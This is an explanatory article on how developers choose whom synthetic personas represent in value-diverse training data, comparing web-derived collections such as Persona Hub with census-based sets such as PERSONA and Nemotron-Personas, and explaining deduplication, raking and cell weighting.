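# Choosing whom synthetic personas should represent in value-diverse training data

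## Personas, synthetic data and the choice of a target

In large language model development, a persona is a description of an invented or reconstructed person. Developers put it in a model's instructions so that the model writes or judges as that person would. They collect the output as synthetic data, which is training material produced by a model rather than by human writers. Training examples made this way are called persona-conditioned data, and they can be questions, answers, or verdicts on which of two answers is better.

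A developer can create personas of any kind, and as many as the budget allows, so they must decide how many of each kind to include. A thousand personas could mirror humanity, one country, or the product's current users. They could also represent every opinion equally, regardless of how many people hold it. When the data concerns right and wrong, this decision largely determines how often each moral outlook (a pattern of judgments about what is right, permitted or valuable) appears in the training data.

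Personas range from a few words to long records. *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Persona Hub collection, uses short ones. When a model is asked for a math problem "with" a moving company driver, the problem is about fuel and delivery distances, and with a chemist it is about reaction rates. Each persona in NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* has a name, age, occupation, place of residence, scores on five personality traits and nine written portraits, on subjects from finances to food. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) also specifies how the person types, including capital letters, emoji and a sample message.

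### From persona to training example

In outline, the developer samples a persona, pairs it with a prompt, has a model generate an answer or a preference, filters the results and trains on what is left. In *PERSONA*, for example, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) built 1,586 personas modeled on the US population. They took their prompts from an earlier collection of questions that people had put to chatbots. They removed entries that had no question mark, had fewer than five words, or that GPT-4 classed as unlikely to divide opinion, which left 3,868 of 8,011.

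They then drew a persona and a question independently. GPT-4 answered the question without seeing the persona, then saw the persona and rewrote its answer to reflect that person's values. The two answers form a preference pair, with the rewrite labeled as the persona's choice. That label is an assumption, though a reasonable one, since a model playing the persona chose the rewrite 96% of the time. With 200 pairs per persona, half for training and half for testing, there were 317,200 pairs in total.

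Personas and topics were deliberately drawn independently of each other. If each persona had received only the topics that people like it tend to raise, a model might have learned to connect a topic with one group and adopt that group's opinion.

Other developers change the order or the starting point. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) starts with real people who responded to the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. A model uses one respondent's demographic profile and answers to write a dilemma, along with one reply that fits those answers and one that goes against them. A second step expands both replies to the length of ordinary chatbot output. The team then trained models with direct preference optimization, which shifts a model toward the preferred answer in each pair and away from the other. The team chose to take 100 respondents from each of 20 countries,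 though the survey didn't require equal samples, so Zimbabwe counts for as much as India.

PersonaFactory applies personas to the user's side of the conversation. It takes an existing chat, rewrites the user's messages in the persona's manner, generates new replies and stores the conversation without the persona. The training data therefore doesn't identify whom each user is meant to represent, so the developer's choice of people affects the model only through the mix of texts.

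Filtering can remove a few of the candidates or most of them. Doan and colleagues kept about 95% of their generated personas after a second model had judged them. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026), which describes NVIDIA's general tool for generating synthetic data, reports a database-query job, unrelated to values, that rejected about 68% of its candidates. Greco and colleagues warn that discarding records can skew the intended mix. Outside research datasets, NVIDIA uses personas in the chat, tool-use and safety-refusal data for its Nemotron models.

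### The narrow default

A model that generates data without personas tends to repeat itself. According to NVIDIA, 10,000 customer queries generated without personas come out as variations on "the same handful of latent personas". This repetition is mostly a waste of computing when the data is math problems, but when the data concerns values, it means that some views are never included.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that draws on their faith, while others would like a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, comparisons between them cannot show that anyone wanted a religious one.

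Their study suggests that something close to this happens. Nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose among replies written to differ in values, and 21 models answered the same prompts. The researchers placed the people's choices and the models' answers on two scales from survey research: traditional against secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) against self-expression. People in every country were spread across both scales. The models' English answers were almost entirely secular and self-expressive, and matched only 41% of human preferences. In 60 to 80% of cases, none of four answers from a model was traditional or survival-minded. Choosing words more randomly did not reliably help, but the models can produce the missing views when asked. Requesting four answers with diverse values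 raised the average chance of at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

Research on moral judgment also finds that models' values vary less than people's. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Nozza and colleagues, 2025) compared models with commenters on an online advice forum over 1,618 real dilemmas. The models' ten most-cited values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for the commenters' top ten. Models matched people well when people agreed with each other but badly when people were divided. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models made nearly identical value choices over 3,000 dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair, while the human participants (only 47 of them) varied widely.

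Some of the sameness that researchers report may come from how they measure it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) described strikingly similar open-ended answers from different models. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) pointed out that two answers to one prompt share a topic and a format, so they score as similar on the usual measure even when their ideas differ. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs passed the cutoff for convergence. The original study's pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity is real. Of 750 metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 models, 80.5% used a river. They also objected that the earlier study had no human baseline. That objection does not apply to Zhang and colleagues or Russo and colleagues, who compared models with people directly.

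The problem persists in newer models. *Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 list its options at each step of planning an answer and let a random number generator pick one. On open-ended chat, this yielded about seven times the variety of plain repeated sampling. Random personas did better on that test than two other published techniques, but worse than a simple request for a list of different answers. A developer who wants only variety therefore has other ways to get it. Personas also let the developer set how many authors of each kind there are, because every example has a known, if fictional, author.

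Whether the author's views come through is less certain. *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) had models fill in a personality questionnaire and compared the results with the answers of a million people. Without personas, Qwen2.5-72B was at best 0.37 away on one measure of distance. Ten different persona sets reduced that to between 0.25 and 0.34, still a clear mismatch. Russo and colleagues found that personas with little more than an age and a gender did slightly worse at matching human moral judgments than GPT models with no persona. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a model for India, Persona Hub's descriptions cut its error against the country's cultural profile by 7.0%, while real survey answers cut it by 18.1%. That result covers only one country, but it fits the other findings, in that a persona seems to steer moral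 judgments to the extent that it contains something about them.

### Pools, targets and combinations

The *target distribution* is the set of shares that the developer wants each kind of person or viewpoint to have. The *source pool* is the set of personas available before any selection or weighting. The two seldom match. For example, Hu and colleagues mined a pool of more than 160,000 personas from blogs, Twitter and Reddit, and their target was the spread of personalities among a million questionnaire takers from 223 countries and regions. They had a model answer as each persona, then selected the personas whose answers best resembled the human ones. Selection cannot add personas that the pool lacks, so if the target calls for a hundred of some kind and the pool has five, the developer must repeat those five or write new ones.

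A target's *margins* are the shares of people in each category of a single attribute, such as age or region. Its *joint distribution* gives the share for every combination of attributes. Different joint distributions can have the same margins. Suppose half of a population is under 40 and half lives in cities. Each of the four combinations might hold 25% of the people, or young city dwellers and older country dwellers might make up 40% each and the other two combinations 10% each. A developer who samples age and residence separately will get the first population even if the second is the real one.

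Sampling attributes separately can produce impossible personas, such as NVIDIA's example of a three-year-old surgeon who has been married for 30 years and lives alone in Singapore. Castricato and colleagues had the same difficulty with standard census data, which gives totals for many attributes but little about their combinations, so they used the individual survey records that the US Census Bureau publishes. Doan and colleagues deliberately drew occupations independently of region because their early Swiss personas were too often watchmakers or software engineers. Their 599 regions and 575 occupations allow 344,425 pairings, so even a bank of 743,010 personas averages only about two per pairing, before dividing them further by age or education.

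### People and viewpoints

All these attributes describe people, and a moral outlook is usually not among them. This matters because a target can be a distribution over people or over viewpoints. A distribution over people weights each view by how many people hold it, while a distribution over viewpoints can give a rare view as large a share as a popular one. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) draws a closely related contrast between two aims. *Density matching* makes a persona set reproduce how common each trait or view is in a real population. *Support coverage* makes the set include every region of the space of traits or views, however rare.

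Getting the people right does not by itself get the views right. The share of a view in a population is a sum over groups:

share of the view = sum over all groups of (group's share of the population × fraction of the group that holds the view)

A census gives each group's share of the population, but unless the personas state their views, the generating model determines how answers vary within each group. Suppose 60% of the population belongs to a group in which 10% would answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and the other 40% belongs to a group in which 30% would. The true share of yes answers is 6% plus 12%, or 18%. A model that gives every persona its group's most common answer will produce no yes answers, even if the personas' demographics match the population exactly.

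Three of the four targets that come up most often are the world population, a national census and the developer's user base. The world-population target gives each kind of person their share of humanity, so a set would contain many more Indian than French personas. The national-census target does the same within one country, and NVIDIA's collection applies it to one country after another. Each country's set leaves out people elsewhere, even if they use the model. The user-base target takes its shares from the people who use the developer's product, so the shares change as the product gains and loses users.

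An even spread over viewpoints gives every viewpoint the same number of personas, regardless of how many people hold it. The developer first has to list the viewpoints, since no census contains such a list.

### Four outlooks, four targets

An example with invented figures illustrates the differences. Everybody in it holds one of four outlooks, A, B, C or D, on one moral question.

| Target | A | B | C | D | Holders of D in 1,000 personas |
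|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 25% | 45% | 28% | 2% | 20 |
| National census | 50% | 40% | 8% | 2% | 20 |
| User base | 60% | 22% | 17% | 1% | 10 |
| Even spread over viewpoints | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 250 |

The world and national sets have about the same number of personas for D but otherwise have little in common. C, for example, has 280 personas in one set and 80 in the other. B is the most common outlook in the world, but among users it has barely a third as many holders as A. The large increase for D comes with the even spread, which gives it 25 times as many personas as the user base does. If every persona contributes 100 training pairs, as in PERSONA, D accounts for 1,000 of the 100,000 pairs under the user-base target and 25,000 under the even spread.

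These counts are exact only if the developer fills quotas. If the developer instead draws personas at random from the world population, a set of 1,000 would usually include between 11 and 29 holders of D. A set of 100 would have a 13% chance of including none, or 37% if the draws came from users, 1% of whom hold D. Quotas remove that risk, but to fill them the developer has to know each persona's outlook, and cannot tell that from a record of age, job and district alone.

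## Web-derived collections that state no target

When a developer sets no quotas, the mix of personas depends on the collection method. Persona Hub is the largest example. Ge and colleagues at Tencent AI Lab derived 1,015,863,523 personas from web text without specifying what share any kind of person should have. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested 200,000 of these personas in *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* and warned that the collection "does not mimic a specific demographic population or actual user distribution".

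The proportions of different kinds of people in Persona Hub hardly matter for its main purpose. Ge and colleagues used about a million of the personas to generate math problems, and a small model trained on the results scored 64.9% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. But they also suggest that governments could use the personas to predict how the public would respond to a new law. The proportions matter a great deal for that use, and for training data about right and wrong.

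### From web text to persona

Ge and colleagues gave a language model texts from RedPajama v2, an open collection of web text, and asked who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike each one. The model generated a pediatric nurse persona for a clinical guideline on injections for children, and a gamer persona for a poll about mobile games.

This procedure counts texts, not people. A blogger with 500 pages can give rise to 500 personas, while someone who writes nothing, and for whom nobody writes, gives rise to none. At this stage, the share of any kind of persona is:

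share of the kind = sum over all types of text (type's share of the collection × fraction of those texts for which the model names that kind of person)

The population does not appear in this formula. The first factor depends on who publishes, and *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) gives an idea of who that is. It examined 10.3 million English-language websites that have a page about their creator. Organizations ran three quarters of them. Of the 2.0 million personal sites with an identified role, 1.1 million belonged to people in the arts, design, entertainment, sports or media. Most of the sites with an identified location were American or British.

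The filters developers use to clean web text then shift the mix of people again. One common set of rules removed 16% of counsellors' pages but 42% of jewelry designers'. These figures cover only English sites with an "about" page, so they don't describe RedPajama v2 exactly, but a persona collection built from web text probably has similar gaps.

The second factor depends on the model's guesses. In two of Ge and colleagues' published examples, the model calls the reader of a linear algebra lesson "she" and the reader of a superconductivity paper "he", though neither excerpt hints at the reader's sex. Any mention of religion or politics in a description may also be a guess.

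### Six rounds of relationships

Ge and colleagues recognized that web text would miss some people, such as a child, a beggar or a behind-the-scenes member of a film crew. To find such people, they asked the model who has a close relationship with a persona they already had. From the pediatric nurse, the model produced a sick child, a colleague and a drug company's representative. A shelter worker can lead to a beggar in the same way, and a film's lead actor to a crew member. They repeated this step six times, citing six degrees of separation, the theory that a short chain of acquaintances connects any two people.

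The expansion adds kinds of people who were missing, but nothing ensures that they appear in the right proportions. The number of beggars depends on how many shelter workers the web text produced and how often the model generates a beggar from a shelter worker. Even if the model followed real acquaintances perfectly, the proportions would still be wrong, because a person known by 30 others can be generated from any of them, while a recluse with one friend can be generated only from that friend.

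The number of personas also multiplies with each round. If every persona led to three more, as the nurse did, a single web text would have 1,092 descendants after six rounds. Ge and colleagues do not report the real rate, or how many of the final personas came from this step. If growth was close to that rate, most candidate personas would come from relationships the model generated.

People who enter this way are also described mainly by their relationship to someone else. The child in the example is described only as a patient, who has a chronic illness, gets regular injections and relies on the nurse for comfort and care. A developer would learn little from this persona about what children think is fair.

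### Removing near-duplicates

By this point there were billions of personas, many of them almost the same. Ge and colleagues removed the near-duplicates with two filters. The first used MinHash, a fast way to estimate what fraction of all the different words in two texts appear in both, with a cutoff of 0.9. The second used an embedding model, which turns each description into a list of numbers so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists, and discarded personas whose similarity to another was above 0.9. After they also dropped low-quality descriptions, 1,015,863,523 personas remained.

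Removing duplicates greatly changes each group's share of the pool. If a pool contains 1,000 software developers with nearly identical descriptions and 50 specialists who resemble nobody else, removing duplicates will eliminate most of the developers and keep all the specialists.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Software developers | 1,000 (95.2%) | 1 (2.0%) |
| Rare specialists | 50 (4.8%) | 50 (98.0%) |

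The effect is the same as giving each developer a weight of 1/1,000 and each specialist a weight of 1. Real cases are less extreme, since the developers' descriptions would differ a little and perhaps 20 would remain. In general, a group's share after deduplication depends on how many distinguishable descriptions it has, not how many members.

This favors occupations with many specialties. It probably favors technical subjects too, since Ge and colleagues noticed that textbooks and research papers yield more specific personas, and specific descriptions are less likely to match each other. They also suggest that a developer who needs only a million personas could lower the cutoff to 0.5, which would merge many more descriptions and change every group's share again.

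Other work on training data treats this reweighting as a choice. *SoftDedup* (2024) describes a method that keeps every text and weights it in inverse proportion to how common it is. If a description makes up a share *p* of the data and has a weight of 1/*p*, it contributes *p* × 1/*p* = 1 in total, the same as every other description.

*FineWeb2* (2025), by contrast, puts some of the duplicates back. Its developers record how many near-copies each web document had, then repeat some documents in training. They set the number of repeats by how often their quality filters reject documents with that many copies. They also describe an earlier scheme with hand-picked repeat counts, in which a document with 101 to 1,000 copies appears eight times. Applied to the example above, that scheme would give eight developers among 58 personas, or 13.8%. A persona collection that came with such a record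 would let its users restore some of the web's original frequencies, though not the population's.

Deduplication also doesn't make moral views equally common, because these filters compare wording and general meaning rather than opinions. For example, a description of a nurse might consist of 30 different words, one of which says that she "supports" assisted dying. If that word is changed to "opposes", the two versions share 29 of the 31 distinct words they contain between them, a similarity of 0.94. The word filter would treat them as duplicates and keep only one of the two opinions. Deduplication would keep the descriptions of both a nurse and a carpenter who agree about assisted dying.

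There is some direct evidence of such side effects, though it comes from images. In *FairDeDup*, Slyman, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained models on about 400 million captioned web images, and on the same collection with half the images removed as near-duplicates. The models did about equally well on standard tests, but removing the near-duplicates widened differences in accuracy between genders. Differences by skin tone and age grew in some cases and shrank in others. The researchers then tried keeping, from each group of near-duplicates, the image that best matched whichever kind of person had been least represented so far, which reduced the disparities in nearly all the cases they studied. Which near-duplicate is kept therefore matters too, and anyone removing near-duplicates from a persona collection would have to make the same choice.

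### A count, not a sample

Ge and colleagues note that a billion personas equal about 13% of the world's population. The arithmetic is right, but the comparison can mislead because it sounds as if they had surveyed one person in eight. A random sample of a billion people would show how common any view is to within about 0.003 percentage points, compared with 3 points for a sample of 1,000. But a larger sample reduces only the error due to chance. If 10% of people hold a view and only 2% of personas do, the collection understates that view by 8 points, whatever its size.

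The personas also do not each correspond to one person. One in the released set, "a film enthusiast who is eager for fresh and authentic narratives", fits millions of people. Another describes a community organization, rather than a person, that wants legal help against water privatization.

The public files are also skewed toward experts. The first release contained 200,000 personas. In February 2025, Ge and colleagues added 370 million "expert personas" with "extraordinary expertise and skills". A developer who combined the two files and drew at random would get a persona from the first release about once in 1,850 draws. This mix may be ideal for generating hard technical questions, but extraordinary experts are rare in any population, and there is no reason to expect their moral outlooks to be typical.

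### Varied jobs, similar answers

The 200,000 personas in the first release cover many subjects. Bernardelle and colleagues used an algorithm to sort them into 15 themes. History made up 11.5%, politics and law 11.1%, and software 8.1%, while a theme combining farmers, chefs and restaurant owners made up 4.6%. The themes are rough (the history theme includes local residents and students), but their shares don't match the world's population, which has far more farmers than historians.

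The researchers then had seven downloadable models answer the Political Compass Test as each persona. The test has 62 statements, some of them about morality, such as whether sex outside marriage is usually immoral. The answers place each persona on two scales, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian. With every model, most personas ended up in the left-libertarian quarter. In the model with the widest coverage, personas reached 49% of the cells in a grid over the whole space, but a cell counts even if only one of the 200,000 personas lands in it.

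Bernardelle and colleagues repeated the test with 20,000 of NVIDIA's US personas, and most of the answers fell in the same quarter, so Persona Hub is not the only cause. The models' own leanings seem to fill in what the descriptions leave out. When the researchers added "right-authoritarian" to the descriptions, all seven models moved in that direction, so the models can express other outlooks if the persona states one. The seven models date from 2023 to early 2025, and they had to choose from four fixed answers. A small check with GPT-5.1 and 100 personas gave similar results. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Lunardi and colleagues, 2024) had earlier reported the same clustering in four small models.

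More text about each persona doesn't necessarily help if a model invents it. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports on about a million personas from six open models, tested on more than 500 questions. Their answers were substantially biased, and the details the models had invented about each person increased the bias. Ge and colleagues plan to add details such as family background and life experience to their short descriptions. Those details could well affect a persona's moral judgments, but the model would again determine who has which background, unless the details come from real people.

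Ge and colleagues offer evidence that different personas lead to different data. They compared math problems generated from pairs of personas and found that the problems were less alike than the personas. However, the problems became more alike when they all had to be about finance and probability. A dataset in which thousands of personas judge the same dilemma is even more constrained, so the math result may not apply to it.

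### Personas from social media

A collection can also start from what identifiable people wrote. In *SYNTHIA*, Rahimzadeh, Monazzah and colleagues (2025) used a model to turn each user's public posts on the social network Bluesky into a short first-person life story. They removed non-English posts, then dropped users with fewer than 100 posts over two years, because the model tended to invent details about them, and users with more than 1,000, because their posts would not fit into the model's input. About 650,000 users remained, and the stories cover about 3,000 of them, drawn at random.

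The resulting set leaves out everyone who isn't on Bluesky, doesn't write in English, or rarely posts. Rahimzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the early adopters of a single platform may not be typical. Still, this bias is easier to deal with than Persona Hub's. Each account produces one persona, and the deduplication applies to posts rather than people, so the set is a random sample of moderately active English-language Bluesky users. A developer could survey those users to find out how they differ from the intended target, but couldn't do the same for Persona Hub because its personas aren't a sample of any group of people.

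The posts only partly support the life stories. In a check of 250 personas, they supported 58% of the statements in a story when the model had fewer than 20 posts, and 75% when it had more than 200.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues also tried to correct the mix of personas afterwards. They had models infer each persona's demographic traits, then matched the personas to the respondents of two American opinion surveys. They measured how far the personas' answers would have to shift to match the distribution of the respondents' answers. The distances were 0.35 and 0.38, against human baselines of 0.06 and 0.08. For Anthology, a rival set of life stories that a model wrote without any posts, the distances were 0.35 and 0.43. Using real posts therefore made almost no difference in the first survey and helped in the second, but most of the gap remained after the demographics were matched.

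Some groups were also simulated less accurately than others. Among income groups, the distance was 0.25 greater for the worst-simulated group than for the best, a gap only slightly smaller than Anthology's 0.28.

### What researchers say about their personas

Persona Hub is not unusual in leaving its target unstated. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 63 peer-reviewed studies that used personas with language models. They searched for the word "persona" in the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI and language-processing conferences between January 2023 and April 2025. Two of them screened the results, and two researchers coded each paper and settled disagreements by discussion.

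In 27 of the 63 studies (43%), the personas represented an undifferentiated "general population". Only 22 (35%) discussed whether their personas were representative. Gender was the most common attribute (25 papers), followed by age (19), race or ethnicity (17), political views (16), education (14) and religion (12). About half of the papers named no such attribute in their main text. Political views and religion are probably the best indicators of a person's moral outlook, yet only a minority of papers named either one.

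A third of the reviewed studies used an existing persona dataset unchanged, and another 16% made only minor modifications, so a mix of personas that nobody chose can spread from one project to the next. The review is limited because it excluded preprints and workshop papers, missed studies that use a different word for personas, and covered experiments in general rather than training data in particular.

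Batzner and colleagues turned their coding scheme into a checklist with six areas. Applied to Persona Hub, it would look roughly like this:

| Area | Main questions | Persona Hub |
|---|---|---|
| Application | What is the task, and in which domain? | Synthetic data of almost any kind |
| Population | Whom do the personas represent, and by which attributes? | No stated population; mostly jobs and interests |
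| Data source | Are the personas new, and how did the researchers make them? | New; web text, relationships, deduplication |
| Ecological validity | Do the personas and the setting resemble real users and real use? | No comparison with a real population |
| Reproducibility | Are the code, the full dataset and the documentation public? | Partial release; simplified prompts |
| Generalizability | Are there baselines, and do the authors discuss limitations and their own background? | Math baselines; authors note the lack of personal detail |

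The checklist does not require a particular target, so "none" is an acceptable answer under population, and that answer is useful to anyone who wants to reuse the personas. But the checklist has no specific question about filtering. For a collection like Persona Hub, a developer would also need to know how many personas of each kind there were before and after deduplication.

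## Matching a national census

A census gives a developer an official count of how many people of each kind there are, which Persona Hub lacks. The developer can turn individual census records into personas, sample personas from a statistical model of the published tables, or weight an existing pool until its totals agree with the census. All three methods can reproduce a country's mix of ages, sexes and regions, but they differ in whether they get the combinations right, such as how many young people are religious. None of them supplies a moral outlook, because census forms have no questions about it.

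### Drawing individual records

Castricato and colleagues built PERSONA directly from the US Census Bureau's individual survey records. Each record holds a real person's age, job, income and household, so the researchers did not have to estimate how those attributes combine, such as how many Filipino Americans in their seventies are retired managers.

A PERSONA profile has 33 attributes, and the Census Bureau's files cover only some of them. The team used published probabilities to add scores for the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They drew core values, quirks and mannerisms from a list they had compiled by hand, and had GPT-4 write the open-ended parts.

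GPT-4 also checked the profiles for contradictions, and the team discarded about 8.5% of the configurations. Some of these presumably contained assembly errors, but real people can also have unlikely combinations of attributes, and GPT-4 can't reliably distinguish the two. A filter like this can therefore make the set match the census less closely. Suppose one group makes up 5% of the profiles before filtering, and GPT-4 rejects 30% of that group but only 7.4% of everyone else. The overall rejection rate would still be about 8.5%, but the group's share would fall to 3.8%.

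With only 1,586 personas, chance also affects how closely they match the census. A trait that half of Americans have would usually appear in 47.5% to 52.5% of a random sample that size, and a group that makes up 1% of the country would get about 16 personas. The personas closely matched the census when the team compared them one attribute at a time.

They also tested whether GPT-4 plays the personas credibly. Eighty people each took on one of 20 personas and chose between answers to ten questions as that persona. GPT-4's choices agreed substantially with theirs, with scores mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 on Cohen's kappa, a measure that discounts agreement by chance. However, the participants were imitating the personas too, so the test shows that GPT-4 and other people imagine a retired Filipino American liberal in much the same way, but not whether such a person would agree with either of them.

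### Sampling from a model of the tables

Public files of individual records cover only a sample of the population, and they blur small areas to protect privacy. For its Nemotron-Personas collection, NVIDIA works from aggregate statistics instead. It uses a probabilistic graphical model, which breaks the joint distribution into a chain of smaller tables. A simple chain might look like this:

share of a combination = share of people with that age and sex × fraction of them with that education × fraction of those with that job

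To create a person, the software draws an age and sex, then an education from the table row for that age and sex, then a job from the row for all three. This rules out combinations such as a three-year-old surgeon, because the row for three-year-olds contains no medical degrees. The software can generate as many people as the developer wants.

Modelers have to assume that some attributes are unrelated because no table links them, or because the only one that does is too large to use. NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_US)* (2025) treats two Americans of the same age, sex and education as equally likely to have a given job wherever they live, so a Kansan is as likely to be a fisherman as an otherwise similar person on the coast. In NVIDIA's Indian set, *Nemotron Personas (en_IN)*, people of the same age and sex within a district are equally likely to have a given job whatever their degree, so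 a surgeon may have a degree in commerce. The Indian census also reports only 26 broad occupations. NVIDIA used a language model to help divide these into about 3,000, so the split within each broad occupation comes partly from the model rather than the census.

Bae (2026), in *Marginal Alignment Does Not Guarantee Joint-Distribution Fidelity*, measured how such assumptions affect the South Korean set. According to the set's documentation, sex, income, education and field of study each influence a persona's occupation independently. The set's one million records match the official figures for age and sex almost exactly, and provincial shares are off by an average of 0.06 percentage points. Education is less accurate, and the share of people with bachelor's degrees is 7.1 percentage points too high.

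The personas match much less well on combinations that include occupation. On a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the link between sex and occupation is 0.36 in official statistics and 0.21 among the personas. Women's share of male-dominated occupations is two to three times too high, although the size of this error depends on how one sorts the job titles into official categories. In a national survey of graduates, the gap between engineering and humanities graduates in plant and machine work is 14.8 points, but among the personas it is 1.0. The personas' rate of military service stays flat at 1.1% to 1.7%, against a baseline of 26% to 29% from conscription figures. Bae also found small errors in the well-matched part. Every province has too many 99-year-old men and no men at some ages between 90 and 97.

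These errors matter for moral data to the extent that experience shapes people's views. A conscript may see questions about obedience or national duty differently from someone who never served. A set of personas can have the right number of men, women, soldiers and engineers and still assign these experiences to the wrong personas.

### Raking a pool to the margins

A developer who already has a pool of personas can match it to a census by changing how much each persona counts. *Raking* adjusts these weights one attribute at a time. It needs only the margins (the totals for each attribute separately), which nearly every census publishes.

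For example, a developer might have a pool of 100 personas: 10 young and religious, 40 young and secular, 30 old and religious, and 20 old and secular. The population is 40% young and 60% old, and 60% religious and 40% secular. The developer starts with age. Because the pool has 50 young and 50 old personas, the developer multiplies the weight of each young persona by 40/50, or 0.8, and of each old persona by 60/50, or 1.2.

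The ages are now right, but the weights of the religious personas add up to 44 and those of the secular ones to 56. The developer completes one round by multiplying the religious weights by 60/44 (about 1.36) and the secular weights by 40/56 (about 0.71).

| | Pool | After the age step | After the religion step | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, religious | 10 | 8 | 10.9 | 14.1 |
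| Young, secular | 40 | 32 | 22.9 | 25.9 |
| Old, religious | 30 | 36 | 49.1 | 45.9 |
| Old, secular | 20 | 24 | 17.1 | 14.1 |
| Total young | 50 | 40 | 33.8 | 40 |
| Total religious | 40 | 44 | 60 | 60 |
| Odds ratio | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Correcting for religion has moved the age totals away from their targets, so young personas now total 33.8 instead of 40. A second round raises that to 38.9, and further rounds bring both the age and religion totals as close to their targets as the developer wants.

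The last row of the table never changes. The *odds ratio* measures the link between age and religion. In the pool, the odds that a young persona is religious are 10 to 40, and the odds for an old one are 30 to 20. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds ratio = (10 × 20) / (40 × 30) = 1/6

The age step multiplies both young groups by the same number. One of them is in the numerator of the odds ratio and the other is in the denominator, so the number cancels. The same happens with the old groups and with each pair of groups in the religion step. Raking therefore leaves the odds ratio unchanged, however many rounds it runs.

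The link between age and religion therefore comes from the pool, not the census. If age and religion were unrelated in the real population, the correct counts would be 24, 16, 36 and 24. The raked pool has the same margins, so checking age and religion separately would show a perfect match, but only 35% of its young people are religious instead of 60%. If the pool came from web text, the wrong link might only reflect the beliefs a language model assigned to young people.

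If a statistics office publishes the full table of combinations, the developer can skip raking and weight each persona by its combination's share of the population divided by that combination's share of the pool. In the example with no link, young religious personas would each get a weight of 24/10, or 2.4. This method, called cell weighting, reproduces the link between traits, but it fails for any combination that has no personas.

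Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, applied both methods to NVIDIA's Korean set. They used sex, six age groups and 17 provinces, which make 204 combinations. None was empty, and neither method produced extreme weights. They measured mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences in share across all combinations. This equals the largest error in the share of any group made up of these combinations. In the example above, the mismatch between the raked pool and a population with no link is 20 percentage points.

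Song and Hong found that the distance between the Korean personas, before any weighting, and the resident register for April 2026 was only 1.81 points. That is about the margin of error of a survey of 2,900 people. The distance from the 2024 census of Korean nationals was 0.56 points, which by the same conversion corresponds to a survey of roughly 30,000. So "matches the census" has no fixed meaning unless the date and population are specified. NVIDIA's documentation names the statistical service but not the tables, their dates or whom they cover. Populations also change after a dataset is built. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the register's distribution moved by more than twice the smallest distance between the register and the personas. This problem is worse for the Indian set, which relies on the 2011 census.

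### The Nemotron sets and their uses

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Personas* (2025) began with a US set in June 2025, and sets for Japan and India followed that autumn. By late August 2026, its listing covered ten countries: the United States, Japan, India, Singapore, Brazil, France, South Korea, El Salvador, Vietnam and Belgium. The listing's total of about 55 million personas counts each written portrait separately. The 6 million American personas, for example, describe one million invented adults from six angles each. The sizes of the country sets also aren't proportional to population (Singapore has more records than Vietnam), which matters if a developer combines them.

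The census tables feed only the second of the pipeline's four stages. In the first, the software draws the five personality scores at random and turns them into short descriptions such as "Generally reserved". In the second, the graphical model supplies the demographic facts. In the third, a language model uses the descriptions and facts to write the person's cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. In the fourth, it condenses everything into portraits of the person in different situations, such as at work, handling money, as a patient or on holiday. NVIDIA tells the model to avoid stereotypes and to suggest cultural heritage through practices and traditions, without ever mentioning it outright.

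*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), the technical report on one of NVIDIA's models, gives the clearest account of how the company uses the personas. To teach the model to use software tools, the developers had one language model play a user, another the assistant and a third the tools. Each simulated user received a persona from the US set and invented a task that such a person might have. This produced 1.5 million training examples. The developers also joined persona records into very long documents and paired them with questions whose answers could be checked with a database query. They added random personas to logic exercises for variety. NVIDIA used the Japanese personas to generate chat and instructions for a smaller Japanese model, which reached first place on a Japanese leaderboard.

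In most of these uses, the persona determines who is asking and doesn't judge the answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* describes a written policy for responding to unsafe requests and an answer-scoring model trained on human preference data. The US census therefore shaped Nemotron's simulated users much more than its standard for a good answer. A developer who lets the same personas judge answers to moral questions would be relying on them more than NVIDIA does in its documented uses.

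### What a census leaves open

The US census doesn't ask about religion, and federal law bars the Census Bureau from compelling anyone to disclose their religious beliefs. India's census does ask, and the fields in NVIDIA's extended sets for the two countries reflect this difference.

| | NVIDIA's US set | NVIDIA's Indian set |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, education, occupation | Yes | Yes |
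| Place | City, state, zip code | District, state, urban or rural |
| Languages spoken | No | Up to three |
| Religion | No | Affiliation, upbringing and practice |
| Big Five personality | Yes | Yes |
| Political views | No | No |
| Views on moral questions | No | No |

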